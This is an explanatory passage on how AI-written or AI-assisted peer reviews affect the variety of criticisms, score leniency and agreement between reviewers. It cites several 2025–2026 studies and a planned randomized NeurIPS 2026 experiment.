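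Giving each reviewer a different AI review might not preserve much variety. Kim and colleagues compared criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two criticisms made the same point, and corrected for its estimated errors. About 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% from two human reviewers. The AI reviewers used models from three companies, so using different models does not remove the overlap.

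*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated reviews, where AI reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did. AI reviews of different papers were also very similar, and the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers. A generic objection repeated across many papers could shift ratings in a consistent direction.

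### Scores when reviewers use AI

Reviewers also use language models on their own initiative. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They found that reviews written with AI help were more lenient towards weaker papers. Ratings in reviews written entirely by a language model fell within a narrower range.

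A narrower range of scores can look like agreement, which is one reason to use chance-corrected statistics. If only some reviewers use AI, leniency can instead widen the gap between their scores and those of other reviewers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites a study in which scores were about 0.14 higher in AI-assisted reviews than in human reviews of the same papers. A shift that small would add little to the ordinary disagreement between reviewers.

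Observational data cannot show how much of these differences the AI caused, because reviewers who choose to use it may have different standards or less time. A randomized experiment at NeurIPS 2026 should avoid this problem. For each paper, NeurIPS plans to randomly assign participating reviewers to work without AI, consult a language model freely or consult it with more guidance. Senior members of the committee will then assess the reviews without knowing how the reviewers worked.

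The announced plan is to study the reviews and how reviewers use the model, and does not mention agreement between them. But the same data could directly test whether access to AI affects agreement, if enough papers have several participating reviewers. If each reviewer is equally likely to be assigned to each condition, two reviewers of the same paper would both work without AI in one case out of nine and both have access to it in four out of nine. Researchers could compare the gap between the two reviewers' scores in these two groups of pairs. Because each reviewer would have a separate conversation with the model, it would be harder to attribute any increase in agreement to their having read the same text. No results appear to be public yet.
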